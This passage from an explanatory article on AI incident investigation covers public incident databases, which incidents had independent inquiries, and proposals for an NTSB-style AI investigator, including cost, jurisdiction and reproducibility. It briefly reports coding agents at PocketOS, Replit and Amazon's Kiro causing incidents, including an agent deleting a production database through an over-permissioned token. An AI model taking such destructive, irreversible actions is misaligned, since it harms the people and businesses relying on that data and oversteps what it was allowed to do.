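Public databases fill part of the gap. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. Both databases rely heavily on published news, and neither organisation can compel a company to supply records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the databases as better suited to public accountability than to government use, and proposes that Congress create a federal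 reporting system. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) is meant to align the EU's reports with the OECD's framework where possible, which would make the reports easier to combine.

### Which AI incidents have had a public investigation

Independent investigators have mostly examined AI incidents in areas where they already had legal powers.

| Incident | Main public evidence | Independent public investigation |
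|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, several Tesla crashes, Ford BlueCruise | NTSB reports | Yes |
| Waymo and the Austin school buses | NTSB preliminary report, NHTSA filings | Still open |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliamentary inquiry | Yes |
| PocketOS | Accounts by its founder and by Railway | None published |
| Replit | The user's account, company statements and press reports | None published |
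| Amazon's Kiro | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times, Amazon's reply | None published |

The three coding agent incidents all lack one. Journalists established a good deal about them, but they could not demand session logs.

### Proposals for an AI incident investigator

OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) observed that an NTSB-style review board had gained little support in the American debate on AI regulation. Smaller versions have since appeared. A framework for Utah's AI sandbox, a state programme where companies try out new products, calls on participants to pledge to publish investigation findings as the NTSB does, according to StateScoop. Lau and colleagues report that a new caucus in the House of Representatives plans to assess the causes of AI incidents. Neither would be an independent investigator, because Utah's companies would report on themselves and the caucus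 consists of politicians.

An investigation could expose trade secrets, customers' data or security flaws that others could exploit, and companies could object for those reasons. Regulators already handle such material. The EU AI Act gives authorities access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and to source code when other evidence is not enough, but requires them to keep what they see confidential. Someone investigating an AI accident could similarly examine a log in private and publish only what readers need to understand the cause.

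Cost depends on how many cases the investigator takes. In a recent budget request, the NTSB said it had more than 1,000 domestic investigations in progress and was supporting over 200 foreign ones. It must investigate every civil aviation accident but only significant events on the roads. An AI investigation body would also have to be selective, because people use AI too widely for anyone to investigate every error. It could start with deaths, large losses and near misses that suggest a new hazard.

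Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The PocketOS deletion involved Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and a rental software firm, and no single regulator oversees all four. Incidents also cross borders, as when an American company's agent interrupts a service in China. For a driverless car or a medical device, an AI investigator might duplicate the work of an existing agency. It would therefore make sense for those agencies to lead in their own fields, with help from AI specialists, and for a new body to take the cases that nobody else covers.

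Reproducing the behaviour may also be difficult. A model can respond differently to the same input, and its supplier may have withdrawn the version involved. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of deleting the database each time it runs the same task. An investigator who repeated the task 20 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the deletion, and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For serious incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that investigators could test the same model version in the same software environment.

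Investigators can still make useful findings without a rerun, as they do after aircraft accidents. At PocketOS, they could establish from records that the token had excessive permissions and that the API had no delay, even if the agent would rarely repeat its choice.

The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them, so it may find the cause of a crash and still be unable to get it fixed. In 2017, after the Williston crash, it asked NHTSA to require cars with automated controls to record what those controls were doing. NHTSA later planned to propose such a rule, but dropped the plan in 2025. In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB closed the 2017 recommendation, classified NHTSA's action as unacceptable, and issued a new recommendation.
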